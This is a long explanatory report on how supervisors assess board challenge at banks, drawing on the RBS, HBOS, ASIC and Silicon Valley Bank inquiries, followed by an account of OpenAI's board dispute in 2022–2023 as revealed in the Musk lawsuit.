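None of these studies provides a score for challenge that a supervisor could use. Elizabeth McCaul, a former member of the ECB's supervisory board, says in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* that the prevailing view is that a bank's risk culture, which includes its habits of challenge, can't be measured. The studies do give some idea of what is normal, which should stop an examiner from treating unanimity as a fault in itself.

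### Quiet records and staged questions

An examiner who relies on minutes can wrongly mark down a board whose directors challenged management before the meeting, or be impressed by a board whose questions were for show.

Minutes may show little disagreement for several innocent reasons. In the Israeli minutes, directors often disagreed during the discussion, and in many cases those in the minority then voted with the majority. Shorter minutes would have recorded only the vote. Lawyers also advise boards to leave things out. *Board minutes under the microscope*, by the law firm Kennedys, suggests noting that lawyers gave advice without describing it, which protects legal privilege but removes part of the reasoning behind a decision. The 2006 exception makes it easier for American banks to include such advice in what they show examiners, but a secretary may still follow the general practice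 of leaving it out.

Minutes also don't show whether a director kept quiet out of caution or had nothing to add. The economist Renée Adams, who studied minutes from Britain's National Health Service, says in Swedish House of Finance's *The Diversity Dilemma* (2025) that directors from minority groups often avoid discussing diversity because doing so carries professional risks. A supervisor would have to ask such directors privately to learn that they had held something back.

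Boards have reasons to keep fuller minutes. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, finds in *Minutes Are Worth the Minutes* (2024) that judges there give more weight to minutes that are thorough, consistent and written at the time. The National Law Review's *Well Crafted Corporate Minutes* warns banks that a board may get no credit for a discussion the minutes leave out, and that regulators take much the same view.

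Minutes are imperfect evidence of challenge because banks write them with examiners in mind. The consultancy Treliant, in *Governance Setting the Stage for Credible Challenge*, tells boards that minutes should contain enough detail for regulators to see directors questioning management. That is sensible advice, but a board can follow it by improving its minutes without asking any more questions. Treliant also warns that directors may speak less freely if a wider audience may read their objections. It says the minutes needn't name the director who asked each question, which protects directors but makes it harder for an examiner to know whom to interview.

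Comparing sources reduces the risk of missing real challenge or mistaking staged questions for it. Interviews and successive drafts of a proposal can show changes that directors won before the meeting. To detect staged questions, a supervisor can start with the board pack. If the directors' questions follow the order of a paper's headings and never touch what the paper left out, someone may have drafted them in advance. Operating records, such as loan files and dated lists of breached limits, are the hardest to stage because staff make them for daily use, not to impress a supervisor. They can also show whether a decision changed anything.

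However, the sources are not fully independent. Managers write the board packs, the chair usually checks the minutes, and the same directors give the interviews. If they all have reason to present the board well, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A recording, a departing director or a junior employee can therefore be very useful.

A dispute at HDFC Bank, India's largest private-sector lender, involved most of these checks. The bank's part-time chairman, Atanu Chakraborty, resigned on 18 March 2026, citing ethical concerns. BasisPoint Insight's *RBI Seeks HDFC Bank Board Meeting Records* (2026) relays a report by the news site Moneycontrol that he gave RBI officials his account, and that the RBI then asked the bank for the minutes and recordings of that week's board meetings to check it.

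The bank's board also hired law firms, which reviewed two years of minutes, meeting materials and communications and interviewed every independent director. *HDFC Bank says legal review did not substantiate former chairman Atanu Chakraborty's claims* (IANS, 2026) reports that neither the records nor the interviews bore out the concerns in his resignation letter. Chakraborty objected that the lawyers had concentrated on compliance, whereas he was worried about certain business practices (IANS, *Atanu Chakraborty calls HDFC Bank's legal review superfluous*, 2026). He declined to name the practices because he thought boardroom matters should stay confidential. A search for breaches would not find a practice that was lawful and properly approved but still troubled a director. Because he wouldn't say what the practices were, outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers missed anything.

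### What changes when someone is watching

A supervisor who sits in on a meeting can see things that minutes leave out, but the directors know the supervisor is there. The closest evidence on how an audience affects a board comes from the National Health Service. Three boards that commissioned health care in London had to hold part of each meeting in public and could discuss confidential matters in private afterwards. For *Challenge in the boardroom*, Pernelet and Brennan (2023) filmed nine of these meetings and classified 418 questions and 510 answers. The directors were more reluctant to offer constructive challenge in public.

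Pernelet and Brennan's companion paper, *Impression management at board meetings*, reports that directors asked about 16 questions an hour in public and 22 in private. Their public questions were milder, and they made supportive comments only in public. Managers were more likely in public to combine several kinds of reply in one answer, which tended to discourage further questions.

In one public session, a director asked why a children's mental health service aimed to reach only 35 per cent of the children in its area. The manager called it a very good question, said that the national health authority had set the target, mentioned other services that helped children, and agreed that the figure looked low. The director didn't press the point. In the private session afterwards, the same director called the target very disappointing and asked whether money was the constraint, and two other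 directors joined in. The chief executive conceded that the earlier answer hadn't been good enough. A supervisor who read only the minutes of the public session would have seen a question and a full reply.

The audience may not explain the whole difference, because the boards kept sensitive subjects for the private sessions, and those subjects attract harder questions. At two of the boards, no members of the public attended any of the recorded meetings, although one of the two streamed its public sessions online. The researcher believes her presence did not affect the directors, but comparing the public and private sessions can't test this because she attended both.

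When a bank supervisor attends a board meeting, directors have a reason to ask more questions than usual, because the supervisor rates the board partly on whether it challenges managers. Directors have a reason to go easier on managers in front of the public, who can embarrass the board. Nobody has published a comparison of the same bank board with and without its supervisor in the room, so it isn't clear whether a supervisor's presence usually leads directors to challenge managers more or less.

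A single visit can also mislead because directors take part differently from one meeting to the next. Pugliese, Nicholson and Bezemer (2014) filmed the meetings of two Australian boards and found that the timing and length of a meeting affected how directors took part. When one board dealt with operational rather than strategic business, a few directors did more of the talking and the discussion was poorer. A supervisor who attended only such a meeting would get a worse impression of the board than it deserved.

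Repeated visits make it easier to tell whether directors challenge management, and directors may also find it harder to keep up a performance for a whole year. The supervisor can check its influence by comparing the minutes of meetings it attended with those of meetings it didn't, allowing for differences in the agenda. If directors sent back four proposals at meetings an official attended and none at the other ten meetings that year, the ten meetings are the better guide to how the board works.

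## Has reading board papers caught trouble at banks in time?

Supervisors keep their successes confidential, so nobody outside the agencies can count how often an examiner read a worrying board paper and got the problem fixed. Most of the public evidence comes from inquiries into banks that got into trouble. An inquiry with access to the board's records can establish whether the papers held a warning, whether supervisors had read them before the damage was done, and how they responded.

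### Royal Bank of Scotland

By 2007 the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) was the ninth-largest bank in the world by market value. In October 2008 it needed emergency loans from the Bank of England, and the British government put in £45.5 billion to prevent its collapse. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's financial regulator until 2013, had supervised RBS, and it examined its own conduct as well as the bank's in *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), using supervisors' files, board minutes, internal audit work and interviews with former directors.

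The part of the inquiry that deals with the board is mostly about RBS's decision to buy the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. In 2007 RBS led a group of three banks that bought it for €71.1 billion, the largest bank takeover until then. ABN AMRO gave the bidders only two lever arch folders and a CD of information, apart from data on LaSalle, its American subsidiary. RBS's directors knew how little this was. The board met seven times about the deal, a committee open to every director met 12 times, and the minutes record that the directors were unanimous at every stage.

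| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| December 2005 | In the RBS board's review of its own performance, a quarter of directors are dissatisfied with how it reviews strategy |
| October 2006 | FSA supervisors close their concern about whether the board challenges the chief executive |
| 28 March 2007 | The board discusses a bid and hears that it is not a "must do" deal and would be risky to carry out |
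| April 2007 | FSA planners decide that risk management is not a high priority for that year's review of RBS |
| 3 May 2007 | Executives tell the committee that nothing they found undermines the case for a bid, though ABN AMRO's controls are less effective than RBS's |
| 15 July 2007 | The committee agrees to go ahead without LaSalle, the part RBS had wanted most |
| 24 August 2007 | Executives tell the committee that the market turmoil raises no material concerns, given ABN AMRO's "advanced control structure" |
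| 17 October 2007 | RBS completes the purchase |
| 23 October 2007 | The FSA writes to RBS that many of the earlier improvements in its governance have lasted |

A supervisor who read these minutes in order would have had questions to ask. RBS had first pursued LaSalle. When it lost LaSalle to Bank of America, the bidders kept the price the same and raised the cash share from 79 to 93 per cent. RBS's own cash contribution rose from €12.3 billion to €22 billion, and it borrowed much of the money for a year or less. The board had figures for RBS's capital after the deal, but the minutes don't record whether directors discussed the effect on capital or on RBS's ability to pay its debts as they fell due. The executives' remarks about ABN AMRO's controls in May are also hard to reconcile with those in August, although a bank's controls can be advanced and still be weaker than RBS's. A question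 about this in August would have come late, because RBS had already published its offer and had few ways to withdraw.

The FSA never received a full RBS board pack between 2005 and the bank's failure. A former director told the inquiry that the FSA had never formally asked for one, and other large banks were not giving it much more. RBS also refused to let supervisors meet most non-executive directors one at a time, because it saw the board as a single body whose members should not be "picked off". The FSA instead met them as a group, at first with executives present.

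Instead, the supervisors relied on examples of challenge that the directors offered, on the directors' impressive careers, and on an oral report from RBS that the board's review of itself was positive and raised no material issues. If this was the December 2005 review, they would have learned from the written version that a quarter of the board was unhappy. A year later, a third of the directors seemed dissatisfied with the board's role in developing strategy.

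The FSA's favourable opinion also meant that RBS qualified in October 2006 for a "regulatory dividend", the lighter supervision the FSA offered to firms that cooperated and appeared to be well run. The supervisors had too little evidence about the board to justify relaxing their supervision.

Information was also lost on its way from the FSA to the board. The FSA sent the chief executive a draft of its 2005 letter to the board and accepted changes he proposed, although supervisors were already concerned that he dominated the bank. The FSA's review team thought one of the changes may have kept directors from seeing how worried supervisors were about commercial property lending.

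The interviews after RBS failed conflict. Directors told the FSA's enforcement staff that they could question executives freely, but when the review team asked for proposals the board had substantially changed, they gave few examples, mainly the size of an investment in Bank of China and some executives' bonuses. In July 2008, before the bank failed, its head of internal audit had privately told the chairman about the "depth of feeling" among board members over their ability to challenge and influence decisions. Colleagues had complained to him of "good news" reporting and of decisions that executives presented as already made. Directors also said that much of the discussion of proposals took place at dinners before the formal meetings, where nobody would normally take minutes.

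Reading the board packs might well not have saved RBS. The FSA's enforcement staff doubted that a fuller risk paper in 2006 would have made the board more cautious about mortgage securities, since RBS shared the industry's belief that the top-rated ones were almost free of risk. A simple capital rule might have done more. The review team estimated that RBS's core capital, on the definition regulators adopted after the crisis, was about 2 per cent of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2007. The new rules require a bank like RBS to hold at least 9.5 per cent in normal times if it wants to pay dividends freely. RBS could not have launched its bid for ABN AMRO if those rules had applied in 2007.

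### HBOS

HBOS, Britain's largest mortgage lender, also lent heavily to property companies. It needed emergency loans on 1 October 2008, and Lloyds TSB took it over. From 2008 to 2011 it recognised £52.6 billion of losses on loans and securities. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015) reports the investigation by the FSA's two successors, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority.

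At HBOS, the board's papers contained warnings. Between 2006 and 2008 Peter Cummings, the head of corporate lending, repeatedly told the board that his division was pursuing a low-risk strategy and that its loans were "good quality". In the same period the directors regularly received a growing list of very large loans to companies rated below investment grade, which are more likely to default. The FCA and PRA found no evidence that the board challenged him about the difference. They also found no evidence of challenge when the internal auditors lowered their rating of the bank's controls from green to amber.

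The packs made such warnings easy to miss. The investor relations team, which usually presents a company to its shareholders, coordinated the monthly reports, and good news got more space than bad. Staff marked important messages in red, but often marked so much text that the red no longer helped. As late as April 2008, according to the monthly report, 22 per cent of the corporate division's credit ratings were out of date and 60 per cent needed attention.

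Some problems stayed below board level. In May 2006 a management credit committee asked for the bank's total property exposure across all divisions, and several parts of the business couldn't supply the figures. An updated paper in July still had many gaps. The committee sent it to the chief executive and the finance director for the annual planning process, instead of to the full executive committee, and the resulting business plan contained no strategy for improving the data. A supervisor who read only the board's papers, and not those of the committees below it, could easily have missed this.

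The minutes gave the investigators little help because they mostly summarised the papers. Those for November 2007 quote a paper on risk appetite word for word without recording any discussion of it. Interviews were also inconclusive. Sir Ron Garrick, a non-executive, called it by far the best board he had sat on, while another witness, a Mr Higgins, recalled an "unwillingness to create dissonance". Jo Dawson, a former head of risk, said that the chairman sometimes gave his own view of a proposal before inviting questions. The FCA and PRA called the direct evidence mixed. They relied mainly on the risks that the directors had not addressed to infer that challenge had been weak.

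They also pointed to inexperience. Of the 12 non-executives who served between 2005 and the failure, only one had a background in banking, and he joined in May 2007. A later review of the inquiry, quoted in Mondaq's *Conflicting explanations around the collapse of HBOS*, found that board and committee minutes were often not full enough to give a definitive record, and that some were missing.

Before 2005, the FSA had identified several of the risks that later sank HBOS, and the bank's board knew the FSA was concerned. But supervisors did not make the bank fix the problems. According to the FCA and PRA, the FSA relied heavily on a bank's managers and did not think it should criticise a business model, in case it seemed to be acting as a "shadow director", an outsider who in effect runs a company. The FSA's own leaders were also poorly informed. In the years before the crisis, none of the reports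 that reached its board mentioned a concern about HBOS's financial soundness. Fuller access to the board packs would have given the FSA more evidence for concerns it already had but was not acting on.

### Seven Australian companies

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates company conduct, used similar methods on firms that had not failed. Its October 2019 report, *Director and officer oversight of non-financial risk*, covered seven large financial companies, including the country's four biggest banks. Non-financial risk includes breaking the law and mis-selling products. A royal commission had recently exposed widespread mistreatment of the companies' customers. ASIC's staff read board and committee papers, interviewed directors and executives, and brought in an organisational psychologist.

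The boards had approved limits for compliance risk, and their papers showed managers operating outside those limits, in some cases for years. ASIC found that directors had tolerated this in a way they would hardly have accepted for financial risk. It also found important information buried in dense board packs, and thought that boards had too little control over what managers sent them. Some directors learned things in unrecorded informal meetings, so their colleagues knew less than they did.

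ASIC read these papers after much of the harm had occurred, and the immediate result was a public report with advice for boards. Unlike the British inquiries, the study applied the same questions to seven companies that were still in business. Its findings suggest that overlong board packs and ignored limits are common faults, which makes them less useful as predictors of collapse, since all seven companies survived.

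Supervisors can act more easily on a breached risk limit than on dull minutes. The board itself set the limit, so a supervisor need only ask why the directors allowed more risk.

### Silicon Valley Bank

American examiners found the board of Silicon Valley Bank ineffective ten months before the bank failed. The bank's main customers were technology start-ups, and its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose sharply in 2022. On 9 March 2023, the day after the bank announced a large loss on bond sales, customers withdrew over $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

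The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision that April, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review drew mainly on supervisory records and interviews with Federal Reserve staff. It suggests that the bank's own records held warnings. The bank had broken its internal limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In 2022 its managers changed the assumptions in their model so that the measured risk fell, without dealing with the underlying problem. Managers did not give the board adequate information about the risks, and the board did not hold them to account.

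Supervisors had seen much of this. In November 2021 they issued six findings on how the bank managed its liquidity. In May 2022 they issued three more, on ineffective board oversight, weak risk management and weak internal audit. That August they rated the bank's governance and controls "deficient-1", so it no longer counted as well managed.

Supervisors then began to draft a private agreement that would commit the bank to repairs, but it was still unfinished when the bank failed about seven months later. They had noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled interest rate risk in several annual examinations, but they did not make a formal finding until November 2022, and they had not completed a planned downgrade. When it failed, the bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

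In his review, Barr blamed the delay partly on a change of policy after 2018. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion. The bank's growth also moved it to a different supervisory team, with a long transition. Barr had run supervision since July 2022 and favoured stricter rules, so he was not a neutral judge, but his views do not affect the dates of the findings.

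In August 2022, seven months before the bank collapsed, examiners rated its capital and liquidity acceptable and only its governance deficient. Under the looser definition the Federal Reserve adopted in 2025, the bank would still have counted as well managed.

Silicon Valley Bank also shows why rules alone may not be enough. Tarullo notes that it and the two other large banks that failed that spring had mostly complied with the applicable regulations. He wants supervisors to catch this kind of lawful but dangerous conduct. The examiners caught part of it but didn't use what they knew quickly enough.

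### Failures, survivors and comparisons

Like the study of minutes from failed American banks, these inquiries leave out the banks that survived. If five of 100 banks fail, and all five had boards that rarely questioned managers, the failure rate among banks with such boards depends on the 95 survivors. If 40 survivors also had such boards, the rate is 11 per cent (5 out of 45). If only five did, it is 50 per cent (5 out of 10). The evidence from an inquiry into the five failures would be the same in both cases.

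Hindsight makes it harder to judge whether board papers gave a warning in time. An investigator who knows that property loans brought down HBOS will notice every mention of property in its papers, whereas a supervisor in 2006 would have seen those lines among hundreds of others about risks that never materialised. The FSA's review team accepted that later events may colour directors' memories of a discussion. It also separated decisions that looked poor at the time from those that only looked poor later, and put the ABN AMRO purchase in the first group.

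Two studies avoid some of these problems by comparing banks that got more supervision with banks that got less. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), used the fact that each of the Federal Reserve's 12 regional districts gives extra attention to its largest banks. A medium-sized bank may be among the five largest in one district but rank far lower in another, so two similar banks can get quite different amounts of examiners' time. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans and had less volatile results, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

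John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), studied what happened after a supervisory office lost most of its supervisory staff. The office oversaw savings institutions in five southern states, and most of those staff did not follow when it moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Examinations fell sharply. Institutions in those states then took more risk than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed.

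These two studies are better evidence that supervision works than any inquiry can provide, because the amount of supervision changed for reasons that had little to do with how well each bank was run. They measured loans, earnings and failures, but neither separated the reading of board papers from the rest of an examiner's work, so the benefit may have come entirely from inspecting loans. The savings institutions of the 1980s were also much simpler than a modern international bank, and losing most of an office's examiners is a bigger change than reading the minutes somewhat more closely.

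### Process and financial risk

American officials who want to narrow supervision say examiners have spent too much time on governance and paperwork. Guynn and Williams's 2026 instructions to Federal Reserve staff follow from that view. Michelle Bowman argued for it in a June 2025 speech, saying that about two-thirds of the largest institutions had unsatisfactory ratings in the first half of 2024, although most of them met expectations for capital and liquidity. Either examiners had found dangers that the financial figures didn't yet show, or they were marking banks down for faults that had little to do with safety.

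Silicon Valley Bank's failure partly supports the critics. Examiners produced dozens of findings but didn't issue a formal one on interest rate risk until four months before the bank failed. A bank with 31 problems to fix can also lose sight of which one could make it fail. Barr's review found that the board often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise.

Tarullo offers an explanation that doesn't depend on who is in office. Senior officials find it hard to monitor what examiners do inside a bank, so they impose procedures. Examiners then have a reason to follow the procedures instead of using their judgement, so the bank can end up answering needless requests while the real danger goes unaddressed. Reviews of the 2023 failures found that the shortcomings had lasted for years, under leaders appointed by presidents of both parties. Tarullo expects such failures to recur even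 under officials who want strong supervision, and thinks AI may eventually be the best hope of reducing them.

The British inquiries found a similar imbalance. The FSA concluded that before the crisis it had been too confident in its ability to judge whether a bank had good processes, and had analysed capital, liquidity and loan quality too little. But the British supervisors' error differed from the one American critics describe. They asked little of RBS, and took its orderly committees as a reason to look less closely at its finances. RBS's board followed proper procedures, took legal advice and met often, but it still approved a disastrous purchase.

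Supervisors who defend the attention to governance reply that governance problems come before the losses. Sharon Donnery of the European Central Bank's supervisory board told Starling Insights that culture and governance were "very much a root cause" of the global financial crisis and of later failures, including Silicon Valley Bank. She also drew on the crisis in Ireland, where she worked at the central bank. Her main practical argument is that a supervisor who deals only with the immediate problem will soon face another with the same cause.

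The timing supports her more clearly in Britain than in California. The FSA had noticed the risk of a dominant chief executive at RBS by 2003, four years before the bank bought ABN AMRO. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners issued their finding about the board in May 2022, before the bank failed but after it had bought most of the bonds that ruined it.

Nobody at the FSA in 2003 could have predicted how much the chief executive's dominance would cost the bank, or which deal would cause the loss, so the same concern would probably not meet the Federal Reserve's 2026 test for a formal finding.

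## What happened on OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023?

No official was reading OpenAI's board papers in 2022 and 2023, so most of what the public knows about its directors comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years. In 2024 he sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, arguing that they had abandoned its nonprofit mission. The case forced executives and former directors to hand over messages and answer questions under oath.

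### Where the evidence comes from

*20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that thousands of pages from the case became public in January 2026. They include partial depositions (interviews under oath before a trial) of Altman, several of his executives and two former directors. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April. On 18 May a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether Altman had misled his board.

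Most of the witnesses had something at stake. Musk owns a rival AI company, and his lawyers wanted to show that OpenAI had hidden things from its directors. Shivon Zilis, a former director, has four children with Musk. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that Musk's lawyers represented her and that her answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, had financial reasons to favor the company. He testified that he still held a stake in it, that the stake had gained value since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

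Minutes would be a useful check on all of them, but The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), which lists the exhibits released up to 1 May, includes none. Those exhibits are mostly emails, texts, tax returns and founding papers from before 2022. According to Lopatto (2026), lawyers at the trial used a deposition to establish that the board had approved the 2018 agreement setting up OpenAI's for-profit arm, but that was five years before the events of 2023. Sutskever couldn't remember when the board had met in 2023, though he said somebody could find out.

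The table gives the main dates and the best kind of evidence for each. A document means something people wrote at the time.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 September 2022 | Mira Murati, a senior executive, lists complaints about Altman's management | Document |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT without telling the board beforehand | Sworn testimony |
| Winter 2022 | Altman tells the board that a safety panel has approved three GPT-4 features | Press report |
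| October 2023 | Helen Toner, a director, co-publishes a paper that mentions criticism of OpenAI | Sworn testimony |
| November 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 Turbo | Sworn testimony, with a dispute over its safety review |
| 16 November 2023 | Four directors sign Altman's dismissal | Document |
| 17 November 2023 | Altman learns of it in a video call | Sworn testimony |
| 20 November 2023 | Staff threaten to leave for Microsoft | Document |
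| 21 November 2023 | The board decides to rehire Altman | Company statement |
| 8 December 2023 | A board committee hires the law firm WilmerHale to review the events | Company statement |
| March 2024 | OpenAI publishes a summary of the review, and Altman rejoins the board | Company statement |

### A board of six

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the nonprofit's directors did not answer to investors. In a 2018 term sheet, one of the trial exhibits, OpenAI warned potential investors in its for-profit arm that the directors owed their legal duties only to the nonprofit. In a November 2015 email to Musk, Altman had proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity".

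Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in 2018. She said in a deposition reported by Piedmont Exedra that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure, which she thought would help OpenAI resist pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. The directors held other jobs, and Sutskever testified that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. He believed that Toner, who works at a Georgetown University research centre, lived in Washington at least part of the time.

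Several directors left during 2023, including Zilis, the investor Reid Hoffman and the former congressman Will Hurd, and the board did not fill their seats before November. Three of the six remaining directors were executives: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board. The others were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

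The three independent directors could not form a majority without an executive's vote. Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year, but testified that it had not been feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which the departures brought about. If the board had filled the empty seats, the dismissal might have failed, or more experienced directors might have handled it better.

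### Releases the directors did not know about

Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company. Zilis also testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" that a launch of that size had happened without anyone telling them.

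Accounts of Toner's deposition differ on which product she meant. Local News Matters reported that the board did not know beforehand about "ChatGPT-4", which would point to the GPT-4 model of March 2023 but is probably a slip. Robertson and colleagues heard the same video and reported ChatGPT, as did Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Toner had also named ChatGPT in a podcast interview two years earlier, which Fortune (2024) summarised. Reports of her exact words differ too. In The Verge's version she was used to the board "not being very informed", a milder complaint than the "not being informed" in Local News Matters.

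The silence about ChatGPT may have been innocent, since OpenAI presented it as a research preview and managers may not have thought it important enough to raise with the board. This does not explain the later episodes, which involved a formal safety check.

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had created a joint panel called the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), separate from the board of directors, to review risky models before release. Toner testified that its procedures became "less slapdash" over time. Robertson and colleagues also quote her saying that making AI models was more like alchemy than chemistry, since there was no settled way to test whether a model was safe.

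In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account from a book by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, which draws on insider accounts. It is a press report rather than testimony, and it doesn't establish whether Altman knew his statement was wrong. But it is the clearest of the allegations, because he made a specific claim that could be checked against the DSB's decisions.

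According to the same account, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. Toner confirmed under oath that she had learned of a Microsoft release without approval. Since Microsoft skipped the check, the complaint against Altman is about his silence. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India release among the red flags that led the board to dismiss him.

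The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, is less clear. Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department did not think a new model needed to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she replied, "No." *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* adds that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the department, and found that he and Altman were saying different things. She called this a "misalignment", which leaves room for a misunderstanding. The article relies on The New Yorker to identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

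It isn't clear whether OpenAI ultimately skipped the review. Local News Matters reported that Toner's concerns grew when OpenAI released the model without one, after Altman had told the board that it didn't need one. But TokenFeed, a much weaker source that summarises press coverage, reported that Murati made sure the DSB reviewed the model anyway. Sutskever, who had included the episode in his case against Altman, testified that he did not know whether the review had happened. David Schizer, a law professor and Musk's expert on nonprofits, said that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He had no knowledge of the facts himself and was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove them.

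So Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman misreported legal advice, while the claim that GPT-4 Turbo went out unreviewed remains doubtful.

### The Startup Fund and Helion

The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested $175 million in young companies. Toner said in her 2024 interview that he had not told them, even though he claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI has described his ownership as a temporary arrangement that let it set up the fund quickly, and he gave up control in the spring of 2024. Nobody has shown that he made money from it. The directors objected that they had judged his independence without knowing about the fund.

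OpenAI also considered a large agreement to buy energy from Helion Energy, which hoped to produce electricity from nuclear fusion but had not shown that it could do so at scale. Altman and Brockman had both invested in Helion. Zilis testified that they disclosed this and did not vote, as people with a conflict of interest are supposed to do. She still thought the idea was "super out of left field" and said it gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach. Zilis counted the episode among those that made her doubt Altman's candour, but by her account, the board knew about the conflict and could have refused the deal. It's unclear whether she raised her doubts in the meeting.

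### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a research paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get round a model's safety rules. Altman asked to speak to her. She testified that the paper worried him because the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI.

Altman had some reason to object, since few companies would welcome a director's published criticism during an investigation. Sutskever, who voted a few weeks later to dismiss Altman, remembered the paper as praising Anthropic, a competitor, and called it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to write. He also testified that he had discussed Toner's position with Altman and had at least once supported asking her to leave the board.

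McCauley testified that Altman then misled another director about whether McCauley thought Toner should leave the board. This allegation made the dispute more damaging. If it is true, Altman was trying to remove a director by misreporting her colleagues' views, which they could discover by talking to each other. That would be much harder for OpenAI to defend than his objection to the paper.

### The memo and the vote

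Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever then spoke to the other independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another.

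Sutskever emailed the memo to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo in a form that would disappear after they read it. He testified that he feared a leak, and that he didn't send it to Altman because Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He also wrote a second memo, about Brockman. When Sutskever was deposed in October 2025, his lawyers still had that memo, but Musk's lawyers had not received it.

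OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then questioned Sutskever about his sources. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. She had also heard a claim from another executive, Brad Lightcap, about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. The memo repeated the claim, but Sutskever had not checked it with Lightcap. He also had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, or to Diane Yoon, who had been present at meetings between Murati and Altman. When Eddy asked why he hadn't approached the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him.

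He told her he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. The memo listed several people the directors might want to interview, but he didn't know whether anyone had done so. He thought the board had rushed the process because its members were inexperienced "in board matters". He also said he had learned no new facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode.

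These admissions weaken the memo considerably, especially on Altman's treatment of his executives, where Murati was nearly the only source. They matter less for the board's other complaints, because the directors knew firsthand that nobody had told them about ChatGPT, and McCauley knew what she had and hadn't said about Toner. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that Sutskever and Murati had materially advanced concerns the board already had.

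On 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. Of the records that came out of the trial, it is the closest to a formal board record of the crisis. Altman and Brockman also lost their board seats. The next day the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, without giving an example.

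Former directors gave much the same reason in court, citing a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's lawyer began his questioning of Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered, "I believe so." When the lawyer said that business associates had called him a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that.

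### The staff revolt and the return

The directors had counted on Murati, but she did not back them for long. Her written complaints about Altman went back to September 2022, when she told him that "constant panic" over projects and goals was causing chaos. She stood by this in her deposition but said her concerns were "completely management related". She also said that the board's process for removing him could not be trusted and that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Toner remembered her as "strikingly unsupportive" and uninterested in telling her team how much she had influenced the directors in their conversations.

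Over the weekend, Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone else who wanted to leave. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and said in a second statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to "effectively supervise the company". It still gave the staff no evidence. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, with Murati's name first. Sutskever signed too, three days after helping to dismiss Altman. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

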